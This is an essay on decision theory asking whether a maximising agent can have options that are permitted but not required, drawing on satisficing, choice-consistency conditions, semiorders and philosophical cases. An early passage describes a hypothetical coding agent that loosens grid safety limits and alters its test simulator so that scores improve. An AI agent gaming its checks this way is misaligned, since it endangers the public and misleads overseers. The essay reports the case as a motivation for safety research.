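# Whether an optimising agent can treat options as permissible without requiring them

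## What it means for an option to be permissible but not required

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. It usually describes an agent by a measure of how good each option is and a rule for choosing based on that measure. The most familiar rule is to take the best option. An agent that follows this rule seems to have one option it must take and to be forbidden from taking any other. In ordinary life, many options are neither required nor forbidden. Someone with a free evening may read, go for a walk or phone a friend, and would do nothing wrong by choosing any of these, even if one would have been slightly better than the others.

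In *Supererogation and Doing the Best One Can*, Zimmerman (1993) asked how a good act could ever be left to the agent's choice if duty always demands the best available act. Norcross (2006) discussed this problem for utilitarianism, the moral view that one ought to produce as much well-being as possible. If every act short of the maximum is wrong, there seems to be no room for acts that are admirable but not required. Sarma (2026) raises a version of the problem for AI in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, arguing that a language model tuned to raise a single score can treat breaking a norm only as a low-scoring move, never as a forbidden one.

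The value that engineers write down for a system leaves things out, and a system that maximises it can do harm as a result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The number of outages falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable maximiser of a flawed score falls below a safety level that an agent acting in complete ignorance could meet, unless the designer conveys an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The conditions are strong, since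 the basic theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Even so, the result gives designers a reason to look for an agent that can settle for a good option, and so to ask whether such an agent makes sense.

### Menus and choice sets

An option is anything the agent could do at a given choice, and a menu is the set of options open to it there. Each option has a value, a number that is higher for better options. The ranking is the order of the options by value, and it shows only whether one option is above another or level with it. A choice rule takes a menu and returns a choice set, the set of options the rule allows the agent to take. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, requires every choice set to contain only options from the menu, and at least one whenever the menu has any.

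An option is required if it is the only member of the choice set, merely permissible if it is in the set with at least one other option, and forbidden if it is outside the set. The word "merely" is needed because a required option is also permissible. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, traditionally makes the same division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls the three categories obligatory, optional and impermissible, with "permissible" covering both the obligatory and the optional.

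A choice set can be read in two ways. Tyson, an economist, takes it to contain the options that the agent might choose, as far as an observer can tell. A moral philosopher takes it to contain the options that the agent is morally permitted to choose. Both readings use the same formalism, but only the first is a prediction about what the agent will do.

### One menu under three rules

Take a menu of four options, A, B, C and D, with values 10, 9.5, 7 and 2. A maximiser must take A. The alternative is satisficing, a term that the economist Herbert Simon brought into the study of decisions for choosing an option that meets some standard, whether or not it is the best or the only one to do so. Tyson writes the general rule as a cut-off. If v(x) is the value of option x and θ(M) is the cut-off for menu M, the choice set is

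C(M) = {x in M : v(x) ≥ θ(M)}, where θ(M) is no higher than the best value on the menu.

Maximising is the special case in which the cut-off equals the best value. A threshold rule uses a fixed cut-off, and a margin rule sets the cut-off a fixed distance below the best value.

| Rule | Cut-off here | Merely permissible | Required | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 10 | none | A | B, C, D |
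| Threshold of 7 | 7 | A, B, C | none | D |
| Margin of 1 | 9 | A, B | none | C, D |

None of these labels belongs to an option by itself. Strike A from the menu and the maximiser must take B, which it was forbidden to take a moment before. The threshold rule still allows B and C. Under the margin rule the best value is now 9.5 and the cut-off drops to 8.5, so B, until then merely permissible, becomes required. (The proofs about threshold and margin rules turn on differences of this kind.)

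A good-enough standard does not guarantee any slack, either. With a threshold of 9.8, the satisficer has to take A, just as the maximiser does. With a threshold of 12, no option passes and the agent needs a fallback, which is why Tyson does not let the threshold exceed the best available value. Nothing in the four values determines the 7 or the 1. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) raises the familiar objection to satisficing that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to say where the threshold lies.

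### Ties, the maximiser's only slack

A plain maximiser has options that are permissible but not required exactly when two or more options tie for the best. Every option in its choice set has the highest value on the menu, so any two of them must be equal in value. In Zimmerman's example, four acts have values 10, 10, 5 and 0. Each of the top two is optional and the other two are wrong, but the agent is still obliged to do one of the top two.

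So the puzzle as first stated is too strong, since maximising does allow some optional acts. But it never permits two options when one is better than the other, as the margin rule does when it allows both A and B. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) counts this as a fault in utilitarianism, separate from how few acts the theory permits. For example, helping a fatherless child may be better than watching television, but common sense permits both.

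Ties are also easily broken. Zimmerman imagines an exact tie between a charitable act and buying an expensive compact disc player, so the agent may do either. If the agent's interest in the player grows even slightly, buying it becomes obligatory and the charitable act becomes wrong.

Ties are also rare when values vary continuously. If two options can each have any value between 0 and 10, each pair of values is a point in a square. The ties all lie on the diagonal, which has no area, so a point drawn from a smooth probability distribution has no chance of landing there. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves the general result for a finite set of candidates whose values are weighted sums of the same list of rewards. Any two distinct candidates tie only on a flat slice of the space of possible rewards, and a finite number of these slices has no volume. If the rewards follow a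 continuous distribution, two candidates therefore tie for first place with probability zero.

The word "rewards" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. At each step the agent is in some state (a position in a game, say) and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does, or with what probability, in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards often count for less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the standard method, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. The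 value of an action therefore includes what it leads to, and a menu may consist of single actions or of whole policies.

Ties between policies are just as rare. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that almost every reward function has exactly one optimal pattern of visits to states. One exception is a reward function that gives every state the same reward, which makes everything the agent could do optimal. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) hold the reward fixed and vary the environment. They show that for any reward that differs between at least two states, all environments except a set with zero volume have exactly one optimal policy among those that assign a single action to each state.

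A very small change to the rewards can break such a tie. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) picks any policy that is tied for best and adds a bonus ε to the reward for each action it prescribes. The policy collects ε at every step, and any departure from it loses some of that bonus, so it becomes the only optimal policy, however small ε is. Random noise can also break the tie. According to *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a smooth random disturbance of the rewards leaves unique optimal actions with probability one, at least where the agent can get from any state to any other.

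All of this assumes that values vary finely, but some do not. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* imagines a scale with three grades: much better than the status quo, much worse, and everything else. On such a scale, many acts would usually tie for the top. Both kinds of scale are used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert 2025) describes training in which people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Those ratings are finely graded, so exact ties should be uncommon. A newer method trains on tasks whose answers a program can verify. If the program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, all the correct answers tie by design. A small extra term, such as a penalty for length, would separate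 many of them.

The coarse scale offers a quick way out of the puzzle. If A, B and C score 1 and D scores 0, an agent that maximises the new score may take any of the first three. *Optimization and Beyond* similarly redescribes the satisficer as someone who optimises for being good enough. This works for a single menu, but the new score no longer shows that A is better than C. Zimmerman's own solution keeps that information by using two sets of values. One set determines what is right or wrong, and the acts tie on it; the other records which of them is better. He concedes that the division may turn out to be unjustifiable. The puzzle also began with the idea of an agent guided by a single value, which his solution gives up.

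### Three questions to keep apart

Talk of "acceptable options" conflates three questions: whether a ranking marks some options as acceptable, whether a choice rule allows more than one option, and whether a trained system in fact uses more than one. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

A ranking only compares options, so someone has to add a threshold, such as a pass mark, to show which ones are acceptable. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* notes that little follows from the claim that value alone determines what is permissible, since a theory that permitted only the worst act would satisfy it. Adding a threshold also doesn't change what the decision rule requires. An examining board may set the pass mark at 50 and still give its one scholarship to the candidate who scored 93. Likewise, a maximiser facing the four-option menu can record that everything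 from 7 upwards is good enough, but it must still take A.

A rule may allow several options while the agent only ever uses one. The standard satisficing learner in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) explores until it finds an action whose value is above its aspiration level, then keeps choosing that action. If the level is just under 7 and the learner happens to try C first, it will keep choosing C, though the rule also allows A and B. Marklund and colleagues need a similar step in their model to choose between policies that may tie for the highest score, so they number the possibilities in advance and pick the tied policy with the lowest number. In language models, training by reward can narrow the output to one of several equally good answers, which researchers call mode collapse.

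Varied behaviour is weak evidence that an agent treats several options as permissible. Language models commonly pick each next word at random according to its probability, and Sarma points out that this can produce an inferior word by chance. Similarly, if a maximiser takes C by mistake one time in ten, an observer will see it use two options even though its rule permits only one.

Sarma's larger argument shows why the separation matters. Sarma reasons that because training compresses every consideration into one number, the finished system cannot hold any boundary as a boundary. But a threshold rule uses one number and still keeps D out of the choice set, however the other options compare. Sarma could fairly answer that adding enough of some other good to D would lift its score over the threshold of 7, and that seems right for any score that mixes everything together. The step from the training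 score to the finished system is harder to defend. Sarma's premise is that maximising an objective determines everything such a system does, but a history of training on a score shows only what shaped the system. One has to examine the system to find out whether it computes that score when it acts and chooses the option that scores highest.

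## Proofs about single choices: which sets of acceptable options a ranking can produce

Suppose that every option on a menu has a different value and that an agent judges options by value alone. The agent should never reject an option while accepting a worse one, so its choice set, the set of options it accepts, must be the best option, the best two, the best three, and so on down the ranking. The menu of A, B, C and D has 15 non-empty subsets, and only four have this form. Any of these four could be the choice set if we consider only one menu, so economists who study choice rules compare what a rule accepts from different menus and check whether those choices are consistent.

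### Two consistency conditions

The condition of contraction, also known as Sen's α after the economist Amartya Sen, concerns menus that shrink. If a rule accepts an option from a large menu, it must also accept that option from any smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, if every option in M is also in N (written M ⊆ N), then

C(N) ∩ M ⊆ C(M),

where C(M) is again the choice set for menu M and ∩ picks out the options that two sets share. The fastest runner in a school, for example, is also the fastest in her own class.

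Strong expansion, a version of Sen's β, concerns menus that grow. If a rule accepts two options from a menu, then from any larger menu it must accept both or neither. If two pupils tie as the fastest in their class and one of them is the fastest in the school, so is the other. The formal condition asks for slightly more:

if M ⊆ N and C(N) ∩ M is not empty, then C(M) ⊆ C(N).

If the rule accepts any option from the old menu when choosing from the new one, it must still accept everything it accepted before.

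Any maximiser meets both conditions. Tyson also proves the converse, in a version of a theorem by Sen. When the number of options is finite, a rule that meets both conditions always picks the options that score highest on some scale.

Say that x holds up against y if the rule accepts x from the two-option menu {x, y}. By contraction, any option the rule accepts from a menu holds up against every other option on it. Conversely, suppose x holds up against every other option on a menu M, and let z be any option the rule accepts from M. The rule accepts x from {x, z} and z from M, so by strong expansion it accepts x from M. Choices from pairs therefore determine the choices from every menu.

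The choices from pairs also form a ranking. Suppose the rule accepts x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. If it accepts z from {x, y, z}, strong expansion makes it accept y too, and if it accepts y, strong expansion makes it accept x. Since it accepts at least one of the three, it must accept x, and by contraction it also accepts x from {x, z}. Numbering the ranking from the bottom up gives the score.

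Tyson assumes that the rule is defined for every menu that can be formed from the options. Without that assumption, a rule could meet both conditions only because the menus on which it would break them are left out.

Under a rule that meets both conditions, two options in the same choice set must have equal scores, so every merely permissible option is tied with another. But the theorem guarantees only that some score exists, and this score may not be the value v that the agent started with.

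### A fixed threshold maximises a capped value

The threshold rule is a case where the two differ. Call the threshold t and give each option a capped value

k(x) = min(v(x), t),

which equals its ordinary value up to t and stays at t from there on. Take a menu on which at least one option reaches t. The highest capped value on that menu is t, and the options that have it are exactly those with v(x) ≥ t. A maximiser of k therefore accepts the same options as the threshold rule. With a threshold of 7, the capped values of A, B, C and D are 7, 7, 7 and 2, and the first three tie for best.

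If no option reaches t, the cap has no effect and a maximiser of k takes the best option available, which is the fallback a threshold rule needs. For example, if two options worth 5 and 3 both fall below t, a maximiser of k has to take the 5, while an agent that only distinguishes passes from failures would accept either.

A threshold rule with this fallback is thus exact maximisation, and its permissions are ties in a coarser ranking. Watching the agent's choices could not settle whether it maximises k or applies a threshold to v, since both descriptions give the same choice set for every menu. So an agent can allow options of unequal value without breaking either consistency condition, as long as the differences above t never affect what it accepts. (Some proposals for capable agents cap the value of each possible outcome and then take the average, which is a different rule. An even chance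 of 14 or 0 has an average value of 7 and would pass a threshold of 7, but its average capped value is only 3.5.)

### A fixed margin, and differences too small to notice

No such redescription works for the margin rule. In one example, options P, Q and R have values 10, 9.2 and 8.5, and the margin is 1.

| Menu | Best value | Cut-off | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 10 | 9 | P, Q |
| P, Q | 10 | 9 | P, Q |
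| P, R | 10 | 9 | P |
| Q, R | 9.2 | 8.2 | Q, R |

The rule satisfies contraction. Removing options from a menu never raises its best value, so the cut-off never rises, and any remaining option that cleared the old cut-off also clears the new one. The rule violates strong expansion, because it accepts both Q and R when they are the only options, but accepts Q and rejects R once P is added.

*Monotone threshold representations* (Frick, 2016) gives an everyday example. A shopper ignores price differences of less than 10 cents between equally attractive candy bars. Offered bars at $0.99 and $0.95, the shopper finds either acceptable. If a third bar is added at $0.87, the $0.95 bar remains acceptable because it is only 8 cents above the cheapest, but the $0.99 bar is now 12 cents above and is ruled out. The shopper can then decide between the first two bars, which the rule could not separate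 when they were the only options.

No score can represent the margin rule's permissions as ties. To fit the pairs in the table, P would have to score the same as Q, and Q the same as R, yet P higher than R. "No noticeable difference" is not transitive, so it can hold between P and Q and between Q and R without holding between P and R.

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce 1956) builds a theory of preference on this observation. Economists usually assumed that indifference is transitive, and Luce objected that people cannot perceive every difference in utility. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki 2010) recounts his best-known example. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is offered 401 cups. The first cup has one cube, and each cup after it has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last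 has five. The drinker is indifferent between any cup and the next, but prefers the first to the last.

Luce called the resulting kind of preference a semiorder. Write x ≻ y for "x is noticeably better than y". A semiorder satisfies three conditions, and each is easy to check for a fixed margin:

- Nothing is noticeably better than itself.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x. Whichever of w and y has the higher value beats both x and z by more than the margin.
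- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then any further option z satisfies w ≻ z or z ≻ y. The values of w and y lie more than two margins apart, so z cannot be within one margin of both.

Scott and Suppes later proved the converse, as Suzuki reports. On a finite set, any relation that satisfies the three conditions comes from some assignment of values and a single fixed margin. A margin rule accepts the options that nothing else on the menu noticeably beats, so Luce's theory describes exactly the choices that a margin rule can make.

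The margin rule also needs more information than a ranking contains. If the three values changed to 10, 9.9 and 9.8, their order would stay the same, but a margin of 1 would then allow all three options. Frick notes that an agent may be unable to tell close options apart, or may deliberately ignore small differences. The margin rule covers both, but only the second agent knows that Q is worse than P and allows it anyway, which is the kind of permission the original puzzle was about.

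### A standard that moves with the menu

Tyson's own theory keeps strong expansion but drops contraction. The main example has four options, w, x, y and z, with values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a cut-off that depends on which options are available.

| Menu | Cut-off | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | 1 | x, y, z |
| x, y, z | 3 | z |
| w, x, y | 1 | x, y |
| w, x, z | 3 | z |
| w, y, z | 2 | y, z |
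| x, y | 1 | x, y |
| x, z | 3 | z |
| y, z | 3 | z |

From each of the three pairs that include w, the agent accepts only the other option. The first two rows violate contraction, because the agent accepts x from the full menu but rejects it once w is removed. The agent never accepts w, the worst option, when anything else is available, yet the mere presence of w lowers the standard from 3 to 1.

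Tyson explains this by the limits of the agent's attention. The agent notices that z is better than x when there are three options, but not when there are four. The theory requires that any preference the agent perceives in a large menu is also perceived in every smaller menu containing both options. The agent is like an examiner who sorts candidates into fewer grades when there are more of them. The examiner gives x, y and z the top grade in the full menu, but gives z a grade of its own when w is absent. Strong expansion still holds because two options that share the top grade on a fine scale also share a grade on a coarser one. Tyson's *Cognitive Constraints, Contraction Consistency, and the Satisficing Criterion* (2007) presents giving up contraction as equivalent to assuming that people perceive their preferences less well in more complex menus.

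The theory assumes that adding an option never makes a choice simpler. Yossi Feinberg gave Tyson a counterexample: a prisoner would find it harder to choose between a firing squad and electrocution than to choose when dinner with the Queen is also an option. Tyson replies that the case is a problem for the theory only if the dinner invitation makes the prisoner notice a preference between the two executions.

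When a menu shrinks, the cut-off may stay the same or rise, but it may fall only if every remaining option is below the old cut-off. Tyson proves that, for a finite set of options, a choice rule is of this kind if and only if it satisfies strong expansion and its choices from pairs never form a cycle.

### How the rules fit together

Frick places Luce's and Tyson's models within one larger family. An agent in this family accepts every option within some distance δ(M) of the best one on the menu, and δ(M) never shrinks as options are added. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) also uses a threshold that grows with the menu. Frick shows that a rule belongs to the family exactly when it meets a condition called Occasional Optimality, which requires every menu to have at least one acceptable option that behaves as a best option would. When a second menu also contains that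 option, two things must hold. If the rule accepts any of the first menu's options from the second, it must accept that option too, and adding options from the first menu to the second must never make another option unacceptable.

Adding contraction to Occasional Optimality gives Luce's model, which uses one fixed margin for all menus. Adding strong expansion instead gives Tyson's model. Adding both leaves only classical maximisation.

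| Rule | Contraction | Strong expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, including a fixed threshold | always | always |
| Fixed margin (Luce) | always | can fail |
| Grades that coarsen with the menu (Tyson) | can fail | always |
| Margin that can grow with the menu (Frick) | can fail | can fail |

An agent in the last row can break both conditions at once. In one of Frick's examples, three options are worth 4, 2 and 1, and the margin is 1 for a pair but 2 for all three. The agent rejects the 2 when the only other option is the 4, but accepts it when the 1 is also available. It accepts the 1 when the only other option is the 2, but rejects it when the 4 is added.

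Contraction does not lead to Luce's model without Occasional Optimality. An agent could accept both options in any pair but only the best of three. Such an agent satisfies contraction, but no fixed margin describes its choices, because it accepts the worst option when the only alternative is the best, and rejects it once the middle option is added.

Frick thinks the wider family fits people better than Tyson's model does. In a 1982 study by Malhotra that Frick cites, people choosing among hypothetical houses picked the one closest to their own ideal an average of 34% of the time from 15 options and 23% from 25. Random picking would give about 7% and 4%. Other studies suggest that adding options improves people's choices at first and later makes them worse. Under strong expansion, a new option either becomes the only acceptable one or leaves all the previously acceptable options acceptable,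 so it cannot remove just the worst of them, as it can under a margin rule. The evidence is indirect because these experiments recorded what people picked, not everything they would have accepted.

If an agent guided by a single value has merely permissible options, then either those options tie on some score that accounts for all its choices, or its rule breaks contraction or strong expansion on some menu. This holds provided that the options are finite in number and the rule covers every menu. A fixed threshold produces such ties, while a fixed margin generally breaks one of the two conditions. The dilemma arises only because of slack. Tyson proves that contraction and strong expansion are equivalent for a rule that always leaves exactly one acceptable option, so only a rule with merely permissible options can satisfy one and break the other.

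### Whether breaking a condition is irrational

Both Tyson and Frick describe limited agents that fall short of a rational ideal, which makes violating a condition look like a defect. Their theorems do not depend on that interpretation. Tyson opens by quoting Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that "there seems to be no logical necessity" for assuming that a chooser ranks all possible options on one scale.

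Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, goes further and argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at the chooser's aims, values or norms. A standard example is a guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. This violates contraction, because the guest accepts the medium slice from three but not from two, yet both choices make sense to anyone who knows the norm.

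One reply is that the example describes the options incompletely. To a polite person, taking the medium slice when it is the largest is different from taking it when a larger one is left. Described this way, the options give no evidence that the guest has changed any judgement. But if every option's description may mention the rest of the menu, no option ever appears on two menus, and no behaviour could violate contraction. For the condition to be useful, we have to specify which features of a menu may count, and Sen argued that this depends on the agent's aims.

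A similar issue arises when an added option gives information about the others. A diner might choose chicken when the only alternative is steak, but switch to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, because this suggests a good kitchen and the diner now expects the steak to be better.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) notes that a range of impossibility results, most prominently Arrow's, make it problematic to require that a group's choices follow from comparisons between pairs of options. It proposes comparing whole sets of options instead, since a choice rule returns sets.

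Of the two conditions, strong expansion seems easier to give up. An agent with a fixed margin can explain every choice by the size of the loss, since a loss of 0.8 is too small to insist on avoiding and a loss of 1.5 is not. R became unacceptable when P was added to the menu because P increased the loss from taking R. A comparable reason is harder to find for Tyson's agent, which accepts x only while the useless option w is on the menu. Limited attention explains this behaviour, but an agent that could see all four values clearly would have no good reason for it unless the presence of w gave it information or made a norm relevant. Whether someone could exploit an agent that breaks either condition depends on sequences of trades, not on single menus.

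A rule that breaks both conditions may still rank options by a single value and accept those above a cut-off, even if the cut-off varies erratically from menu to menu. A rule can be described this way exactly when its acceptances and rejections never form a cycle. For example, it cannot accept x while rejecting y on one menu, accept y while rejecting z on another, and accept z while rejecting x on a third. An agent that uses a single value and a cut-off cannot produce such a cycle, because it accepts one option while rejecting another only if the first has a higher value.

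### What picks among the acceptable options

A choice set with several members does not determine which one the agent will take. The agent might use a second criterion to decide. Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson (2013), in *Two-stage threshold representations*, study agents that first keep the options whose value f reaches a cut-off for the menu, and then take the one with the highest value on another scale, g. For example, an engineer might keep every design that is strong enough and then build the cheapest.

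When the first stage selects only options that tie for best, the second adds nothing new, because maximising one ranking and breaking its ties by another produces the same kinds of behaviour as maximising a single, more detailed ranking. This includes the fixed threshold, whose acceptable options tie once value is capped at the threshold. An agent with a threshold of 7 that always takes the cheapest of A, B and C is therefore a maximiser. If it breaks the ties by v instead, it becomes the maximiser of v it was meant to replace. In either case, if the second criterion is binding, an option that passes only the first stage is not permissible.

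If the cut-off varies between menus, two stages can produce cyclic choices. In an example by Manzini and colleagues, x, y and z have f-values of 1, 0 and 2 and g-values of 1, 1 and 0. The cut-off is 1 for the menu {x, y}, so only x passes, and 2 for {x, z}, so only z passes. For {y, z} the cut-off is 0, so both pass and the agent picks y for its higher g-value. The agent therefore picks x over y, y over z and z over x.

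If an agent always picks exactly one option, a two-stage model can fit any pattern of choices. Suppose we number the options in any order to get g, set f equal to minus g, and let the cut-off for each menu be the f-value of the option the agent picks. The options that pass are then those with a g-value no higher than the pick's, so the pick wins the second stage. An observer who sees one choice per menu therefore learns nothing from finding that a "good enough, then best on something else" model fits. The model is testable only with a further restriction, such as a cut-off that never falls as the menu grows.

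An agent could also pick at random from its choice set, with equal or unequal probabilities. In the random-choice models that Frick mentions, by contrast, every option on the menu has some probability of being chosen, so none is strictly excluded.

The theories of Tyson and Frick don't specify how an agent picks among acceptable options, and how much that matters depends on the rule that makes them acceptable. An agent with a fixed margin of 1 never ends up more than 1 below the best option, however it picks, but an agent with a fixed threshold of 7 may take an option worth 7 when another is worth 1,000. Tyson considers this gap an advantage because it leaves room for influences outside the model, such as shop displays and advertising that carries no information, which could steer a customer towards one of several products that all seem good enough.

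## Arguments from cases: whether choosing less than the best is ever reasonable

The theorems about choice rules do not settle whether an agent who knows that one option is better can reasonably choose another. Philosophers and economists have argued about this mostly through cases, and one of the oldest is the sale of a house.

### When to stop looking

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that standard economic theory requires a chooser to put a value on every possible outcome and know how likely each one is. He saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity. In his alternative, the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first option that leads only to satisfactory ones. Simon tried this on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, could be played in about 10²⁴ ways, but he needed to examine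 fewer than 100 lines because he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best move. This was the original form of satisficing, a word he introduced in a companion paper of 1956.

Simon's house seller regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The obvious objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, so a rational seller should not treat the two alike. One of Simon's answers is that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and so may never get to choose between the two. The seller can then use the satisfactory price to decide when to stop, and can calculate what that price should be.

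Suppose that every offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that each look at a new offer costs c, and that the searcher may look as often as she likes. She now holds an offer of x. A new offer y helps only if it is higher than x, so one more look improves her position on average by

∫ (y − x) dy, taken from x to 1, which equals (1 − x)²/2.

Another look is worth its price as long as this amount is larger than c. The two are equal when

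x = 1 − √(2c).

If c is 0.02, the stopping value is 0.8. With an offer of 0.7, one more look would gain 0.045 on average, which is more than c, so she should go on. With an offer of 0.9, it would gain only 0.005, so she should stop. If she follows this rule, she looks five times on average and accepts an offer averaging 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 for the five looks leaves 0.8, so the stopping value is also the net result she can expect from continuing.

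Simon proved similarly that the lowest offer the seller should accept for the house on any day equals the price she can expect to get if she does not sell that day. If there is a last day, she can calculate these minimums by working backwards from it. With one offer a day, no cost of waiting and three days to sell, she should accept no less than 0.625 on the first day, no less than 0.5 on the second, and any offer on the third.

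A searcher who accepts 0.85 settles for less than the best offer she could get, since she would eventually be offered 0.99 if she kept searching. But holding out for it is impermissible, because further search would leave her worse off on average. Stopping and continuing are equally good only when the offer is exactly 0.8, so at any other value she has no option that is permissible without being required. The example appears to give her one only because it is easy to confuse the best offer with the best thing to do now.

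Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, points out that this conflicts with what most people think, which is that the seller may take a good offer or, just as reasonably, wait for a slightly better one. This may be partly because the stakes are small. A searcher who stops at the first offer above t nets (1 + t)/2 − c/(1 − t) on average. When c is 0.02, the best stopping value nets 0.8, while stopping values of 0.7 and 0.85 net 0.783 and 0.792. Any value between those two loses less than the cost of a single look. Holding out a little longer is a mistake, but hardly anybody would criticise it. Tenenbaum gives the maximiser two further replies. The seller's best available rule of thumb may be too coarse to separate the possible stopping points, or she may have no exact rate of exchange between money and convenience, in which case some of her options are not fully comparable.

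The seller needs almost complete information about future offers to calculate the ideal acceptance price. Simon thought that real sellers start high, then adjust as offers come in. Their aspiration level, the least they count as satisfactory, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which requires an agent to run the best program that its hardware can run. The best program is the one with the highest expected value, taking into account the time it spends calculating. For example, a chess player with five minutes on the clock would lose on time if they examined every line to find the best move, and might win more games by looking four moves ahead than six. Unless two programs tie for best, the player must run the best one, even though it will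 sometimes choose a worse move than others on the board. An observer could mistake those choices for a willingness to settle.

Simon saw that satisficing could turn out to be a form of maximising in this way. He wrote that if the costs of search were known, we could speak of the optimal degree of persistence, but that people generally don't know those costs. That seems right about people, but it doesn't help with the original puzzle, because someone who can't tell which option is best hasn't knowingly passed it over.

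### Turning down the better option knowingly

In a 1984 symposium with Philip Pettit, Michael Slote argued that a person can see that one option is better, take another that is good enough, and be perfectly reasonable. One of his cases is a person who turns down a snack that would do him some good because he is content as he is. *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Couto's 2006 review of a collection of essays on the subject, explains what such a case has to exclude. Kate has dined well and refuses a friend's chocolates because she has had enough. If she is watching her weight or wants to get back to work, she is taking less of one good to have more overall, and a maximiser would do the same. The case supports Slote only if Kate expects to enjoy the chocolates, expects no drawback of any kind, and refuses them anyway.

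Pettit replied that if Kate judges that eating the chocolates would be better, she has a reason to eat them and no reason to refuse.

Tenenbaum's test makes this reply hard to reject. A seller would be content with $150,000 for her house, and it seems fine for her to accept that sum even though waiting would probably bring more. Now suppose that a single buyer offers her a choice of $150,000 or $160,000. Other things being equal, it would be absurd to take the lower offer. Yet if $150,000 were acceptable as the only offer because it was good enough, it should be acceptable here too. The cases differ because refusing the lower offer no longer means more weeks of uncertainty. A defender of satisficing can say that accepting less is permissible only when holding out is a burden, but a maximiser will count that burden as a reason against waiting.

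The philosopher Chris Tucker thinks that much of this debate conflates two ways of choosing less than the best. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, he compares two women who know all their options and how they rank, so neither has ignorance as an excuse. Mary wants as much good as she can get but gives some up because of what Tucker calls a countervailing consideration, something that counts against the better option and is independent of how good that option is. For example, the better option might violate someone's rights. Suzy doesn't much care about getting the most. She wants enough for its own sake and chooses an option because it gives her enough. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for Suzy's way of choosing.

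Most philosophers accept that some choices like Mary's are reasonable. Besides rights, Tucker's examples involve special ties to family and friends, and pairs of goods that no common scale can rank. His remaining example is a genie who offers any level of well-being you name. A higher level is always available, so a maximiser has no acceptable choice. Some philosophers conclude that every choice in this case is irrational, but many think it is reasonable to name some very high level and stop. If it is, an agent may knowingly take less than it could have had in at least one situation with a single value and no ties. The example requires an endless menu, because a finite menu always has a best option or a tie for best.

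Tucker finds no argument in the literature that supports Suzy in particular. He says even Slote ends up defending someone like Mary. In Slote's later work, a moderate person always has a reason to take what is best, but not needing any more counts as a separate reason against taking it.

Tenenbaum's own defence starts from the kinds of aims people have. Someone who wants to run a marathon has not settled which race to enter or how fast to finish. Any race within a range of years would fulfil the aim, and training for it takes many separate actions spread over months. Tenenbaum argues that maximising is impossible with aims like this, so a rational person has to be guided by what is good enough. This seems a good account of much of everyday life. But if the aim does not rank a race in May above one in October, the runner who picks October has not turned down anything better. The choice is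 permissible because the aim does not rank the two races, whereas Slote needed a case in which someone reasonably turns down a better option.

### What counts as enough

In 1990 Thomas Hurka distinguished an absolute and a comparative version of "good enough", which correspond roughly to the threshold and margin rules. Suppose an official can raise a comfortable town from 90 to 100, or a starving one from 10 to 20, and a half-hearted effort would achieve nine-tenths of the final level in either town. Under an absolute threshold of 80, the official may leave the comfortable town alone but must make a full effort for the starving one. Under the comparative version, a half-hearted effort is permissible in both towns. If the idea behind satisficing is that people who are already well off have a weaker claim to more, only the absolute version expresses it.

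Even the absolute version seems to suit some goods better than others. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka thinks that it has some appeal for subjective goods such as pleasure, but not for objective ones such as the development of one's talents. We don't usually think that a gifted musician has less reason to improve than a mediocre one. In a similar case from Couto, Kate values knowledge of geography and can take either a pill that contains 12 units of it or one that contains 6. Choosing the smaller pill seems odd, whereas refusing a second helping of chocolate may look like moderation. These judgements suggest that the appeal of "enough" depends partly on the good in question, perhaps because we expect to tire of food and pleasure. If so, cases about snacks are weak evidence for a general permission to choose less than the best.

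### Preventing good for no reason

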